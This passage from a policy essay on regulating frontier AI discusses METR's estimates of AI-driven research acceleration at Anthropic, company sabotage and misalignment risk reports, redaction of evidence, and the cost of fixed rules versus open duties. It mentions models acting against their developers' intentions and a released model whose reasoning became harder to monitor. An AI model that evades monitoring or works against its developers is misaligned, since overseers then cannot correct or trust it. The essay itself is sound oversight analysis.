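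Even the observed pace of improvement is uncertain, although METR had unusually good access, with staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold of two falls in the middle of that range, so the choice of method could decide whether Anthropic had crossed it.

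### What company risk reports argue about

Companies have also begun to make arguments about overall risk. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Longer reports followed in February and August 2026.

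The 186-page August report covers three main threats, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considers both what its models can do and how well its safeguards work. It raised its rating of the misalignment risk from very low to low. After finding the lapse in its filters, it also retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above low. If Anthropic had based the report only on capability thresholds, it would have had no reason to make the second change.

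METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report and had access to a private version of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain and called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

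The two organizations agreed about the risk and were less sure about the threshold, which is the reverse of what the substitution argument predicts. But agreement about the risk was easier to reach because "low" covers a wide range of probabilities, while the threshold was a precise factor of two. They might have disagreed far more about whether the yearly probability was above 1 in 10,000.

Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research as very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The review is the best evidence against the substitution argument because it shows that an outsider can check an argument about risk without replacing it with a test score.

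It is limited evidence, because the company controls much of what reviewers see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions. Capability assessments have the same weakness. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

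A regulator with legal powers could demand the redacted evidence. It would also need people able to judge a 186-page argument, and enough of them to cover every provider.

### Few providers, many decisions

In Kaplow's model, a rule is worth writing only if people will use it often. That seems to favor leaving the duty open, because it is expected to cover few companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it.

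But even a few providers can make many decisions. Suppose that ten providers each release one model a year and must judge four specified risks per model, for a total of 40 decisions a year. Suppose also that AI changes so fast that lawmakers have to rewrite the rule or standard every year. The table uses the same imaginary costs as before. A rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a legal standard costs 20 to write and 5 per use. The last column adds 3 per use of the rule for its extra mistakes.

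| Decisions a year | Standard | Rule | Rule, with extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 110 | 140 |
| 40 | 220 | 140 | 260 |
| 800 | 4,020 | 900 | 3,300 |

With 40 decisions, a fixed capability rule is cheaper than an open-ended duty only if it produces few extra errors. Alder and Rowan show that crude capability tests are likely to produce many. The small number of providers therefore weighs against a fixed rule, though less than it first appears.

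The last row is realistic too. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. With four risks each, 200 models would require 800 decisions, enough to make a rule cheaper despite its mistakes. The chairs urged the Commission to keep the duties limited to the most advanced models, for example by raising the threshold. Doing so would also weaken the economic case for turning the duty into a rule.

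### When neither capability nor risk decides

A risk-based duty could also harden into procedural requirements. Officials would check that a developer had a framework, appointed someone to manage risk, gave evaluators 20 days and filed a report, without deciding whether the model was too capable or too dangerous.

Under such a system, the developers of Alder and Rowan could both comply. Alder's developer would describe the model's risk as "moderate", explain its reasons and release the model without having to reduce the risk.

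There is already some evidence of this. The Commission's first questions to providers were mostly about matters it could check in documents, and Illinois auditors will compare developers' conduct with their own frameworks. American law has moved further in this direction than EU law, because under the Code a provider still may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. But the provider judges that by its own criteria. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is therefore enforcing definitions it has little power over, and that a provider can meet the requirements while disclosing little.

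In one of her examples, OpenAI reported that it had become harder to monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. An official checking documents would find that OpenAI had disclosed the problem. But whether the release was acceptable is a judgment about risk, which neither the disclosure nor a capability test settles.

Procedure still has some value. METR could dispute Anthropic's conclusions only because Anthropic had written them down, and a record of what a developer knew would help a court after an accident. Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points at which providers must make value judgments, such as how to count refusals. Providers would explain their choice at each point, and officials could compare the answers and challenge unusual ones. This could get providers and officials arguing about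 risk again, but the list would become another checklist if officials only checked that every question had been answered.

### Ways to keep the duty open

To use tests and lists without letting them replace the duty, lawmakers could give them expiry dates, accept equivalent alternatives, or require developers to justify each proxy.

An expiry date forces someone to reconsider a list before it can continue, although firms may keep using the list after it expires, as US companies do with the old lease-accounting figures. The Code's chairs asked only for regular reviews, for example every two years, and a list under review stays in force until somebody changes it. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, as METR's original chart showed, it grows 64-fold between two-yearly reviews. Companies can revise their own policies faster. Anthropic (2026) lists three new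 versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July. But frequent revision also makes it easier to relax a threshold just before a model reaches it.

Accepting equivalent alternatives works best where the objective is clear, as with the Code's security measures. An expert can check whether a different form of encryption keeps a model's parameters secret. It is much harder to show that a probability estimate protects the public as well as a capability tier does, because the comparison requires measuring the risk.

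Requiring justification does the most to keep the proxy connected to the risk. A provider that signs the Code must justify its tiers and, in its report on each model, describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Larch's developer could write that its case holds only if there are no more than 20 serious attackers a year, the filters block at least 99 percent of dangerous help, and nobody steals the model. Officials could monitor these conditions without calculating the probability of a catastrophe. However, developers may copy one another's explanations, and an official who cannot judge them may accept any that look complete.

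A threshold could also expire when its justification fails, rather than on a fixed date. If the filters began to block only 90 percent of dangerous help, Larch's threshold would lapse at once, and the developer would have to make a new case for keeping the model on the market. Under a fixed two-year term, the old threshold could stay in force for months after its justification had failed. Tying expiry to the justification would work only if its conditions were specific enough to show when they were no longer met, so a regulator would have to reject vague ones before the release.
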